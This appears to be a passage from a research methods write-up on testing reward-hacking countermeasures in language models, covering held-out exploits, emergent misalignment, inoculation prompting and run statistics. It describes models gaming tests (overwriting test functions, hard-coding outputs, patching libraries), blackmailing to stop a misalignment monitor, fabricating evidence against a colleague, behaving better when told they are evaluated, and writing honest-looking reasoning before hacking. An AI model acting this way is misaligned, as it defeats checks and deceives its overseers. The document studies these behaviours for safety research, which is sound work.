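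Which change to the prompt makes the test harder depends on the countermeasure. Inoculation prompting permits the hack during training, so the harder test uses a prompt that gives similar permission. For a countermeasure that tells the model not to touch the test files, the harder test removes that prohibition. If hacking then returns, the model had learned to obey the rule when it is stated, and future users will not think to state it.

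### The untreated model must hack too

Every test described here needs an untreated run that hacks on the held-out exploits as well as on the training tasks. Otherwise, a 0% hack rate for the treated model on those exploits is not evidence that the countermeasure stopped hacking from spreading, because hacking didn't spread without the countermeasure either.

An untreated model may fail to hack because it cannot carry out the exploit, like Qwen 3 4B in EleutherAI's test. The team then needs a larger model or a flaw that is easier to exploit. Alternatively, the model may be able to hack but not do it, like Qwen 3 32B when it was not asked to. The team then needs a model that generalises more readily or more exposure to hacking in training. To distinguish the two cases, the team can run the test once with an explicit request to hack. These requested hacks should be excluded from the main result.

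Before looking at any treated model, researchers should also measure how often untreated models use each held-out exploit and decide which of these exploits are informative. Someone who sees the treated results first may be tempted to drop the exploits on which the countermeasure failed and call them unrepresentative.

### Counting exploit types, not rollouts

In this invented example, a team has eight exploit types, all flaws in coding environments. For each type, the team trains one untreated and one treated model on the other seven, for a total of sixteen training runs. It then tests each model on the omitted type with 500 rollouts. The team decided in advance to ignore any type on which the untreated model hacks in less than 10% of rollouts.

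| Type left out | Untreated | Treated | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the test function | 62% | 4% | 58 |
| Ending the program early with a success code | 55% | 12% | 43 |
| Hard-coding expected outputs | 48% | 9% | 39 |
| Returning an object that equals everything | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Reading a file of answers | 35% | 6% | 29 |
| Patching a library the tests use | 28% | 31% | −3 |
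| Changing the tests' input data | 2% | 1% | not counted |
| Slowing the clock that times the program | 1% | 0% | not counted |

Across the six informative types, the average hacking rate falls by 32.7 points, from 44.7% to 12.0%. Pooling the rollouts, 3,000 in each condition, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31 to 35 points, but this interval only describes how precisely the team has measured these six types. To estimate the effect on exploits it hasn't thought of, the team has only six observations, one per type. Treating the six falls as the data gives a standard deviation of 20.4 points and an interval of about 11 to 54 points, ten times as wide. Collecting 5,000 rollouts per test would narrow the first interval but leave the second almost unchanged.

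The wider interval still describes the average over many exploit types. A developer worried about the next unknown exploit needs the range for one more type, which by the same method runs from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 89. This calculation is crude because it uses only six observations and assumes that the falls follow a bell curve. Still, the countermeasure may not help against a new exploit, since it had no effect in one of the six cases already tested.

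A perfect record would also say less than it seems to. If a countermeasure works on all n held-out types, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 39% for six exploit types, 21% for thirteen (the number EleutherAI held out), and 11% for all twenty-six. These bounds also assume that the types are a random sample of the exploits that matter, which they aren't, because researchers can only hold out exploits that somebody has already found.

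The team should hold out related exploit types together. If it trains on replacing the test file and holds out replacing the test function, a model can pass by learning about test files in general, so the team learns little about distant exploits. Splitting the types once into two halves, as EleutherAI did, takes far fewer training runs than leaving out one type at a time, but then all the test types share one trained model. If that model is unusual because of its seed, every result will be skewed in the same direction.

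### Where to find unseen flaws

Building new flaws is slow, and researchers who build both the training flaws and the test flaws tend to make them alike. A collection of accidental flaws is therefore valuable. *Terminal Wrench*, by Bercovich and colleagues, contains 331 tasks with such flaws. The team ran more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks, with an added instruction to look for ways past the checker. They then tried the 395 most promising tasks again and kept those with confirmed hacks. The tasks cover system administration, machine learning, software engineering and security. The exploits are specific to each task, so a model can't pass them all with one trick, as it can in the LeetCode environment.

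The dataset's 3,632 hacks fall into eleven categories. The largest, with 2,243 hacks, contains solutions that pass the tests but implement no real logic. Others include faking the expected output, reading the checker's source code, and replacing system programs. These are natural groups to hold out, but they overlap, with hacks averaging 1.8 categories each. A team that holds out the replacement of system programs must also remove from training every task where that hack occurred under another label. Source benchmarks overlap too, with 88 of the 89 tasks in one source also appearing in another, and they are uneven in size, with 241 of the 331 tasks coming from a single source.

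Models that were told to hack produced all of the hacks in the collection. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) warns that the instruction is still visible in the original hack records, so a detector trained on them could learn to spot the instruction instead of the hack. Its researchers used versions of the records with such mentions removed. To test a countermeasure, a team should give its untreated model the tasks without the instruction and see whether it hacks them. It may well not, because a confirmed flaw shows only that some strong model could exploit it when asked. Even when told to hack, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2%.

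The tasks also lack an exact check because their own checkers are flawed, so the team must either write stricter ones or rely on a judge and human readers, as Bercovich and colleagues did. The exploit records are public, so newer models may have trained on them, in which case the flaws would no longer be unseen.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is another source, with tasks for agents that use tools. It compares two closely related models and finds substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. That is a good sign for its use as test material, since the tasks can detect a difference in the tendency to hack between related models.

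Results should be reported separately for each source of exploits. *RH-Detect* (2026), which compares detectors of reward hacking across several datasets, cautions that a strong result on one dataset is limited evidence about an unseen source, and it reports the average across sources alongside the pooled score. The pooled score gives the most weight to the source with the most records. In Terminal Wrench, one benchmark supplies nearly three-quarters of the tasks, so a countermeasure that worked only on that benchmark would still look successful overall.

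## Measuring spillover separately from hacking

A model that exploits an unfamiliar flaw in an unfamiliar environment is still reward hacking. Spillover is misbehaviour outside such tasks, for example blackmailing an employee or inventing evidence against one. Researchers usually call it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* recounts the experiment that gave rise to the name, in which a model trained only to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

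In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments became misaligned in a similar way. Outsiders have no access to those environments or to the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, so three teams looked for the effect in open models in 2026. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom), a replication from AISI, found uneven spillover. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) found almost none. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny) found a clear rise. The three studies also reached different conclusions about inoculation prompting, the countermeasure aimed most directly at spillover.

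### Four possible outcomes

A countermeasure can lower hacking, spillover, both or neither. Patching every flaw should lower both, because the model never learns the habit that would spread. Developers use inoculation prompting to lower only spillover.

Jose, in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), cites an Anthropic result in which models whose training prompt included a rule against hacking took longer to learn to hack but ended up more misaligned. A team that stopped training early and only counted hacks would have judged the rule a success. Jose and Stastny tried a different countermeasure, synthetic documents that presented hacking as acceptable, and their model hacked about as much as before and became more misaligned.

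Spillover therefore needs its own measurement on the same four models as the hack rate.

### How researchers test for spillover

Scenario tests put the model in an invented situation where it could gain from doing harm. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme, and with it the model's own influence, if one more human portfolio manager is found to have broken securities rules. The model fails if it fabricates a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company is about to start using a system that can detect misalignment, and finds information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the rollout. Jose and Stastny sampled each scenario 100 times and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for misconduct in the transcripts.

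In an automated audit, one language model sets up situations over several turns to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the conversation. Jose and Stastny used Petri, an open-source tool with 173 starting situations and 38 scoring scales. They kept the 101 situations relevant to misalignment and eight scales, including unprompted deception of the user and cooperation with misuse. They chose these scales partly because the models scored differently on them, which can make differences look larger than they would on scales picked in advance. Judging by their names, at least two of the situations also test reward hacking in code. These belong with the hack rate, because if they stay in the spillover score, a countermeasure that reduces only hacking will seem to reduce spillover slightly as well.

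Asking a model direct questions is the easiest way to test for spillover. A standard set has eight questions, including how to make a quick buck and what the model would wish for, and a judge rates the answers. Weak models can fail these tests because they are confused. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges, which worked well for Claude, sometimes mistook garbled text for strategic reasoning. One judge scored a helpful answer about firearm safety 17 out of 100, where anything below 20 counted as misaligned. The team replaced all the judges with a single strict one that flags only clear ill intent, such as deception or deliberate harm.

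They also dropped two of Anthropic's six tests. One counted replies such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The other required the model to decipher a coded message, which most of the open models couldn't do, so they scored 0% whether or not they were misaligned.

### What a combined score can hide

Teams usually average their tests into one number, which a single test can dominate. AISI uses an average called the malign generalisation score. Among its runs with synthetic documents and no hints in the prompt, the highest score was 12.8%, for Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. That model framed its colleague in 65% of attempts but disrupted the monitor in only 4%, and it gave misaligned answers to 2.5% and 5.5% of two sets of questions. The framing test accounted for 84% of the total. In a repeat run with another seed, the model framed its colleague in 39% of attempts, and the combined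 score fell to 10.0% even though the other three results got worse.

The four results for the 65% run average 19.3%, but the combined figure is 12.8%. In all twelve rows of scores that Golechha and colleagues tabulate for their main settings, the combined figure is the sum of the four tests divided by six, as if the two discarded tests still counted as zeros. This doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but it makes the percentages a third lower than a plain average, so they look too low when compared with another team's.

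Jose and Stastny average the eight Petri scales and the two scenario tests, so Petri makes up 80% of the score. Several of the scales overlap, since "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention" all rate the same conversations for general badness. The unmodified Llama model already scores 0.265 when the team leaves out Monitor Disruption, so the score is not a share of misaligned answers. A score of 0.30 in this study would therefore mean something quite different from 30% in AISI's.

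Reporting each test's results separately solves most of this problem. Recomputing the average with each test left out in turn, as Jose and Stastny did for Monitor Disruption, also shows whether a conclusion depends on a single test.

### What the three studies found

The studies differ in their models, their tasks and how the model came to know about the exploits.

| Study | Models | Training tasks | Source of the exploits |
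|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | programming-contest problems, three exploits | a prompt that describes and forbids them, or synthetic documents |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | varied coding tasks, many exploits | the model's own search |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 103 problems with wrong tests, two exploits | a prompt that describes them, in some runs after synthetic documents |

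In AISI's runs with the exploits in the prompt, every model learned to hack at most settings, but misalignment varied by model and by test. In the worst of these runs, Olmo 7B and 32B mainly framed their colleague (18% and 27% of attempts), while GPT-OSS 20B mainly disrupted the monitor (18%, against 4% for framing). GPT-OSS 120B's misalignment barely changed. In the runs with synthetic documents, Olmo 32B ended significantly more misaligned than a control trained the same way with the exploits disabled. Olmo 7B scored even higher, but its control had also become more misaligned, so the evidence that hacking caused the rise is weaker.

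A configuration mistake gave some models both the documents and the descriptive prompt. One of them, an Olmo 7B model, had the highest combined score in the main settings, 14.8%. GPT-OSS 120B, which was also affected by the mistake, became significantly less misaligned than its references, which surprised the team.

AISI tested inoculation prompting on Olmo 7B with six versions of the training prompt, one run for each. Two versions requested or permitted hacking, two discouraged it, one was neutral and one added nothing. The model learned to hack under all six, and did so soonest when the prompt requested it. Inoculation is meant to reduce misalignment, but misalignment on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague was highest in runs with inoculation prompts. Single runs can't show that the prompts made misalignment worse, because in another setting changing only the seed had moved the Frame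 Colleague result from 65% to 39%. The team also later came to expect less misalignment under the training setting these runs used, so there may have been little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded hacking on a much wider range of tasks, and the hacking carried over to some tests the models had never trained on, including ImpossibleBench and a chess environment where the model can cheat. In one test about obtaining more processors than the rules allow, a model computed its answers before the timer started, which the designers hadn't expected. On other tests, the models often gave up after trying one exploit. Misalignment was nearly absent. Scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed around zero, Petri showed no significant differences for GPT-OSS 120B, and misalignment rates on the direct questions were about 1%. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which sometimes failed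 Monitor Disruption but had also done so before training.

They then tried to cause misalignment on purpose. They took a model that already hacked and trained it for about 50 more steps with prompts that called hacking the mark of a "broken, misaligned model", while still rewarding the hacks. Hacking dipped briefly and recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

Jose and Stastny trained each run for only 24 steps, with five runs per condition when the prompt alone described the exploits and four when the model had first learned from documents. Misalignment rose when hacking set in and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Two inoculation prompts kept misalignment scores close to those of models that had not learned to hack. One described passing the grading script as the only goal, and the other described hacking as helpful and aligned in this case.

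The documents had the opposite effect. After learning to hack, models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on them, and they scored higher on all ten components. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008, comparing whole runs). Before any hacking, though, the documents had seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, kept this view in debates, and rated its own kind of hacks more kindly. A team that tested only the model's stated opinions would have approved the countermeasure.

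Jose and Stastny suspect that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one. To test this, they wrote another set linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right. A model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to hack. Learning to hack had not changed how often the ordinary model gave such reasons.

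### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. GPT-OSS 120B is the only model in more than one study, and hacking barely changed its misalignment in AISI's prompted runs or in Yudelson and Ivanov's. Misalignment rose clearly in Olmo and Llama. But both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models did become misaligned after imitating insecure code. AISI's researchers wonder whether still larger models would show more spillover. Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) showed with reasoning models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

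Spillover may also depend on how the model learned about the exploits. In every run with clear spillover, the model had first been given a description of reward hacking, in a prompt or in documents. Such descriptions might lead the model to see its exploits as examples of a known kind of misbehavior, which it might not do with exploits it finds on its own. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this plausible but point out that spillover occurred without documents in both AISI's and Anthropic's prompted settings. None of the three studies trained the same model in the same environment with and without the descriptions, which would test the explanation directly.

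The two teams also disagree about whether a larger variety of exploits increases spillover. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised the three exploits available, and that a larger variety would force models to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which would spill over more. Yudelson and Ivanov used a larger variety and saw less spillover. They suggest that a few universal tricks might make a model see itself as a reward hacker, while many tricks give it only a set of tools. Jose and Stastny found clear spillover with two exploits, which fits this explanation better, although Yudelson and Ivanov think Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as their own. Both teams proposed their explanations after seeing their results, and nobody has varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else fixed.

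AISI also noticed that when training penalized models for drifting away from the starting model, some wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. The runs without the penalty, where the reasoning mentioned the hack, showed more misalignment. AISI observed this in only a few runs and doesn't claim a causal link. The penalty can't explain Yudelson and Ivanov's null result, because they didn't use one.

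Selective publication could also make hacking appear to spread more reliably than it does. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post claims that several private attempts to produce misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and went unpublished, though nobody can check this.

### Comparing runs with equal hacking

A countermeasure that reduces hacking will usually reduce spillover too, simply because there is less hacking to spread. To find out whether it also weakens the link between the two, researchers need to compare runs that hack equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment is 0.30 in untreated runs, which hack in every rollout, and 0.05 in patched runs, which never hack. If misalignment grows in proportion to the hack rate h, then less hacking alone predicts

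misalignment = 0.05 + h × (0.30 − 0.05)

At a hack rate of 20%, that is 0.10. Here are four invented countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Hack rate | Misalignment | Predicted from hacking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 20% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 100% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A cuts misalignment by two-thirds, exactly as much as its lower hack rate predicts, so the drop isn't evidence that A weakens the link between hacking and misalignment. A is still useful, but if hacking returned, for example because the monitor missed a new flaw, misalignment should return too. B reduces hacking and also breaks the link. C nearly breaks the link but leaves hacking unchanged, which is the aim of inoculation prompting. D lowers misalignment relative to the untreated run, but the remaining hacks produce three times as much misalignment as expected. A prompt that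 prohibits hacking could have this effect if the model learns to disobey it.

The straight line is an assumption, and the evidence for it is poor. *Conditional misalignment* reports an experiment that trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers in different proportions. When the test prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on a mix with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after a mix with 90%. On some individual questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose. These models were trained to imitate bad code, so the curve for reward hacking may look different. But if it has the same shape, cutting the hack rate to 20% in the invented example would by itself leave a score of about 0.27, and A's score of 0.10 would be a big improvement.

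Measuring the curve of spillover against hacking rate is safer than assuming its shape. The team can train untreated models in environments where only some of the tasks have the flaw, or save copies of the model while hacking is spreading. It then compares A's spillover with that of untreated models that hack in about 20% of rollouts. The team doesn't need the curve when both groups hack in nearly every rollout. Jose and Stastny come close to this case with inoculation prompting, because the inoculated models also learned to hack and the two groups still differed in misalignment.

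### Counting the hacking that training reinforced

Two models can end training with the same hack rate after very different histories. One may have hacked in 90% of rollouts for most of its training until a late penalty brought the rate down to 20%, while the other never exceeded 20%. Because spillover comes from updates made throughout training, the total amount of hacking that training reinforced may be a better measure of a model's exposure to hacking than its final hack rate.

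Jose and Stastny make a similar argument to explain why their document-trained models, which began hacking sooner, did not receive more training in hacking. Once every attempt at a problem is a successful hack, all the scores are equal and their training algorithm stops changing the model. Each run therefore reinforces hacking mainly during the transition to it, and by roughly the same amount whether that transition comes early or late. Consistent with this, misalignment stayed flat after hacking had taken over. However, most of these runs had only 9 to 14 steps left by then, and they did not deliberately vary the amount of reinforced hacking.

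The weights that Lyu and colleagues give for a similar algorithm make it possible to put numbers on this. With eight attempts at a problem, k of which are rewarded hacks while the rest fail, the hacks receive a combined weight of

√(7k(8 − k)/8)

With eight attempts per problem, the weight on hacks is 2.5 if one attempt is a hack, 3.7 if four are and 0 if all eight are. In one hypothetical run, hacking spreads from no attempts to every attempt within 20 steps, with an average weight of 3 per problem during the spread. It stays there for the remaining 280 steps, which add nothing because the weight is 0, so the run's total is about 60. In another, a penalty holds hacking at two unpunished attempts in eight for all 300 steps, and the total is about 970. The second run reinforced hacking about sixteen times as much as the first, even though its final hack rate is 25% and the first run's is 100%.

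That does not prove it will be more misaligned. For hacking to stay at 25% while those attempts earn reward, something else has to push against it, such as penalties on the hacks the monitor catches. Nobody knows whether punishing one hack undoes the spillover from rewarding another. Screening makes the hack rate hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that a screened model may hack often while learning from few of its hacks.

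The dose is easy to record because the training software already computes a weight for each rollout. A team with exact labels can add up the positive weights on hacks and plot misalignment against the total. If treated and untreated runs fall on the same curve, the countermeasure works only by reducing the dose. The plot may reveal little, since Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to hack robustly on many tasks without any change in their scores on the misalignment tests.

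### Scores near zero and scores that start high

As with held-out exploits, the untreated model must show the problem first. Someone who applied inoculation prompting to Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model would almost certainly find no misalignment afterwards, whether or not the method works. Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% takes about 2,300 answers from each model for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. That figure accounts only for randomness in the answers, and collecting more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs.

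It helps to check that the tests can detect misalignment in the model at all. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B to imitate insecure code, its combined score rose by only about four points, and its scores on the direct questions hardly changed. A flat result on those questions is therefore weak evidence about such a model. Internal activations are another possible signal. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found a pattern in them, the "toxic persona" feature, that predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment. The studies described here did not test whether this feature can distinguish between two models that both score zero on behaviour.

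Low scores can also depend on the wording of the test. In the experiment with mixed data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when the test questions lacked the Python formatting instruction, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. Researchers can repeat each spillover test with cues from the training tasks, such as a request for code or the training prompt. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. AISI found signs of this when it added a sentence such as "This is an evaluation" to the prompt of a misaligned Olmo model. The model's misalignment fell more than when the prompt asked it to act ethically, though the differences were small and the team tested only two models.

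The opposite problem arises when the set-up raises misalignment before any hacking. Anthropic reported no such rise from its documents, but AISI found that the documents alone significantly raised the combined scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. In Jose and Stastny's study, documents raised Llama's Monitor Disruption score from about 0 to about 0.9. This added roughly 0.09 to the combined score, of which that test is a tenth, and left almost no room for hacking to raise the test score further. Diluting the documents to 1% of the training text did not help.

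Measuring the change from each model's own starting point corrects for much of this. Without Monitor Disruption, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents alone raised the score as much as learning to hack did in the ordinary model. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the model with documents by four times that amount. Hacking explains only part of this rise, because training the same model in the patched environment also raised its score, to 0.334. Subtracting that score leaves about 0.10 for the hacking itself. The success of inoculation prompting also means less on this version of the score, because the ordinary model had a rise of only 0.033 to prevent.

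### Whether inoculation prompting works or the test changed

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts, and so changes how much they differ from the test prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this difference can produce part of the benefit. A model trained with one fixed sentence in every prompt may learn to show all its new behaviour only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence for the test then hides the misalignment, regardless of what the sentence was about.

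To test this, they repeated seven earlier experiments with additional controls. One control used irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. These suppressed some of the learned behaviour in most set-ups but strengthened it in one. Another control replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no single sentence could serve as a cue. On a dataset of harmless reward hacks, this removed most of the reduction in misalignment that the fixed prompt had produced. In that experiment, training with the model's default system prompt and testing with a different one also lowered misalignment substantially.

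They also describe a problem with prompts that request exactly what the training data contain. Given such a prompt, the model already produces output that matches the data, so it has little to learn and acquires neither the wanted nor the unwanted behaviour. It then appears less misaligned only because it has learned less.

Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted behaviour, and that earlier results are right in direction but may overstate the effect. Their evidence is limited because they trained fairly weak models by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and ran one seed per data point. Rewording the prompt may also weaken real inoculation, so the effect it removes may not all be an artefact.

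Because of their objection, reinforcement learning experiments still need another control, a run in which an irrelevant sentence of similar length replaces the inoculation prompt. Suppose misalignment is 0.30 with no added sentence, 0.20 with an irrelevant one and 0.08 with the inoculation prompt (invented numbers). Inoculation appears to lower misalignment by 0.22, but 0.10 of that comes from adding any sentence and only 0.12 from what the sentence says. AISI's neutral prompt is close to this control, but AISI did only one run per prompt, which is too few to settle the question. Jose and Stastny compared inoculated runs with runs that had no added sentence, so part of the reduction they found could also come from adding any sentence.

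Results from imitation training are mixed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment in several settings. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. But Jose found that simple prompts such as "Please reward hack whenever you can" failed to prevent misalignment when the hacks were more realistic and had a plausible excuse. Only a prompt close to the one used to generate the hacks prevented it. General prompts may work better in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own hacks with the permission in its prompt, so the permission covers whatever hacks it writes.

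Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only in response to certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, the cue was sometimes a prompt with a similar form to the inoculation prompt but the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back. Prompts are more likely to bring it back if they put the model in an internal state like the one during training, so a team can't find all the triggers from their wording alone.

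Later training on harmless examples doesn't guarantee alignment either. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues report that a few hundred such examples restored alignment in a misaligned model, but *Conditional misalignment* found models that passed the standard tests after 10,000 and still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code. Jose and Stastny's results favour inoculation during reinforcement learning, and their five runs per condition are better evidence than AISI's single runs. But spillover tests of an inoculated model should also use the same variety of prompts as the hacking tests, plus one that forbids hacking, because a low score under a neutral prompt could mean that the model never learned the misconduct or that the test didn't trigger it.

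## How many training runs a claim needs

A hack rate or spillover score measures one trained model, but a claim about a countermeasure covers every model that developers might train with it. Testing one model on more tasks measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how a second run would turn out. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mainly on the number of runs, and most experiments have few.

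### Why thousands of rollouts can count as one observation

Because hacking reinforces itself, most runs end with either very little hacking or a lot. In the early version of the LeetCode environment, most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hack rate of 40% to 60%. Small chance events can decide which outcome a run reaches. In one of those runs, which used a penalty and a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and those hacks earned more than the average rollout. By step 100, about a fifth of all rollouts were hacks. The monitor might have caught those first few hacks if the tasks had come in a different order.

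Suppose ten training runs produce 1,000 test rollouts each. Six runs hack in 90% of their rollouts and the other four hack in 1%, so the overall hack rate is 54.4%. Treating the 10,000 rollouts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 55%. Treating each run's hack rate as one data point gives an interval of about 22% to 87%.

A standard formula converts clustered data into the equivalent number of independent rollouts. With N rollouts in total, m per run, and ρ for the share of the variance that comes from differences between runs,

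effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the example, ρ is about 0.77, so the 10,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, or little more than one per run. Collecting 100,000 rollouts from the same ten models would still give the equivalent of about 13 independent ones.

The 54.4% average also doesn't describe any of the ten models, as a chart with one dot per run would show. The number of runs that break out into hacking is often a more useful summary. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once answers that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones.

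### Error bars that leave out the runs

*Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny's study of spillover in Llama, contains both kinds of error bar. Each comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with repetition, and recording how much the average varies. For the main chart, Jose and Stastny pooled the evaluation scores from all the runs in a condition and sampled from the pool. The condition with documents has about 400 scores, 101 per run, but they come from only four training runs. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this method can understate the variation between runs, so they reduce each run to a single score and resample the runs instead.

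Pooling the scores from all runs can give a much narrower margin of error than resampling the runs. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Suppose the middle two scored 0.43 and 0.49, and that scores within a run have a standard deviation of 0.25 (these three numbers are invented). Pooling the scores gives an average of 0.46 with a margin of about ±0.03, while resampling the runs gives ±0.06. Even that is probably too narrow, because resampling four values can't produce anything more extreme than those four. The usual formula for small samples, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from four values, gives ±0.12.

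Jose and Stastny's conclusion holds under the stricter analysis because they also ran an exact permutation test, which needs no estimate of the spread. The test calculates how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the labels on the runs were arbitrary. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. The documents had the higher score in every pairing of runs, and no other division gives as large a difference, so p is 1/126, or 0.008. Without the Monitor Disruption test, p rises to 0.016 (2/126) against the ordinary hacking runs and 0.024 (3/126) against the inoculated ones.

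The test counts only the reinforcement learning runs. The chart shows the models before reinforcement learning as single models, and all four runs with documents seem to have started from the same one. If so, the four runs show how much reinforcement learning varies from one starting point, but not how much repeating the training on documents would change the result. Monitors have the same problem, since ten runs that all use one trained probe give little evidence of how another probe, trained the same way, would perform. A team that wants to recommend a recipe has to repeat every step that involves chance.

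### What a handful of runs can show

In a permutation test with equal groups, swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to divide the runs. With three runs per condition there are 20 ways, so p can't fall below 0.10, even if every untreated run hacks constantly and no treated run ever hacks.

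| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p | Highest breakout chance compatible with no breakouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 53% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 45% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 26% |

The last column applies the earlier 95% bound for held-out exploits, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), to n clean runs. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 hours of high-end graphics processor time per run for a model with only 4 billion parameters, so 59 runs would take about 470 to 710 hours.

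Screening with exact labels kept hacking near zero in three early runs, but hacking broke out in four of ten later runs. The later runs were twice as long, which may have contributed, but luck could also explain the difference. If the true chance of a breakout is 40%, three runs in a row will be clean 22% of the time. Even four breakouts in ten runs are compatible with a true chance anywhere from 12% to 74%. The probe that Wong and colleagues built from earlier runs prevented breakouts in all seven runs with new seeds, but the true chance of a breakout with that probe could still be as high as 35%.

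Showing that a countermeasure has an effect takes far fewer training runs than measuring how often it fails. On the hard LeetCode problems, all ten untreated runs ended in hacking. If three treated runs were all clean, the chance of the three clean runs all landing in the treated group by luck would be 1 in 286 (p = 0.0035). That would be strong evidence that the countermeasure helps, but its failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

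The extra untreated runs lower the p-value, and they can serve as the comparison for several countermeasures at once. If k countermeasures share one untreated group and all the runs vary equally, the most efficient design gives that group about √k times as many runs as each countermeasure. With four countermeasures, that is twice as many. The shared runs must use the same code, tasks and settings as the treated ones, because untreated runs from an older version of the environment may differ in ways nobody recorded.

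A t-test does not escape these limits, though it can give a very small p-value with only a few runs. Suppose three untreated runs hack in 85%, 88% and 90% of rollouts and three treated runs in 1%, 2% and 3% (invented figures). A t-test gives a p-value far below 0.001. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so it treats the small spread among the treated runs as evidence that the next one will land nearby. But if one treated run in three starts hacking heavily despite the countermeasure, there is still a 30% chance that all three runs are clean. Their scores would then look exactly like these, so the small spread doesn't show that such failures are rare.

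A single run in which reward hacking breaks out despite a countermeasure is enough to prove that the countermeasure can fail. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) also accepts single runs for measurements whose variation he can estimate within the run, such as a system's speed averaged over many prompts, but not for gains from training or for claims that a method is stable across runs.

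### Hard problems against easy problems

Wong and colleagues' experiment on problem difficulty shows that what ten runs can establish depends on the outcome measured. They built two easier problem sets of the same size as the standard hard set, one a random sample of the whole collection and the other made up of the easiest problems. The untrained model succeeded on 20% of attempts on the hard set, 38% on the random sample, and 49% on the easiest problems. They trained ten untreated models on each set and tested them all on the same problems.

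All ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, but only six of the ten on the easy set did. If difficulty didn't matter, the chance that all four clean runs would land in the easy group is 4.3%, and the chance that all four would land in the same group, easy or hard, is 8.7%. Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for yes-or-no outcomes, therefore gives a p of about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. One more clean run in the easy group would have brought p to 0.03.

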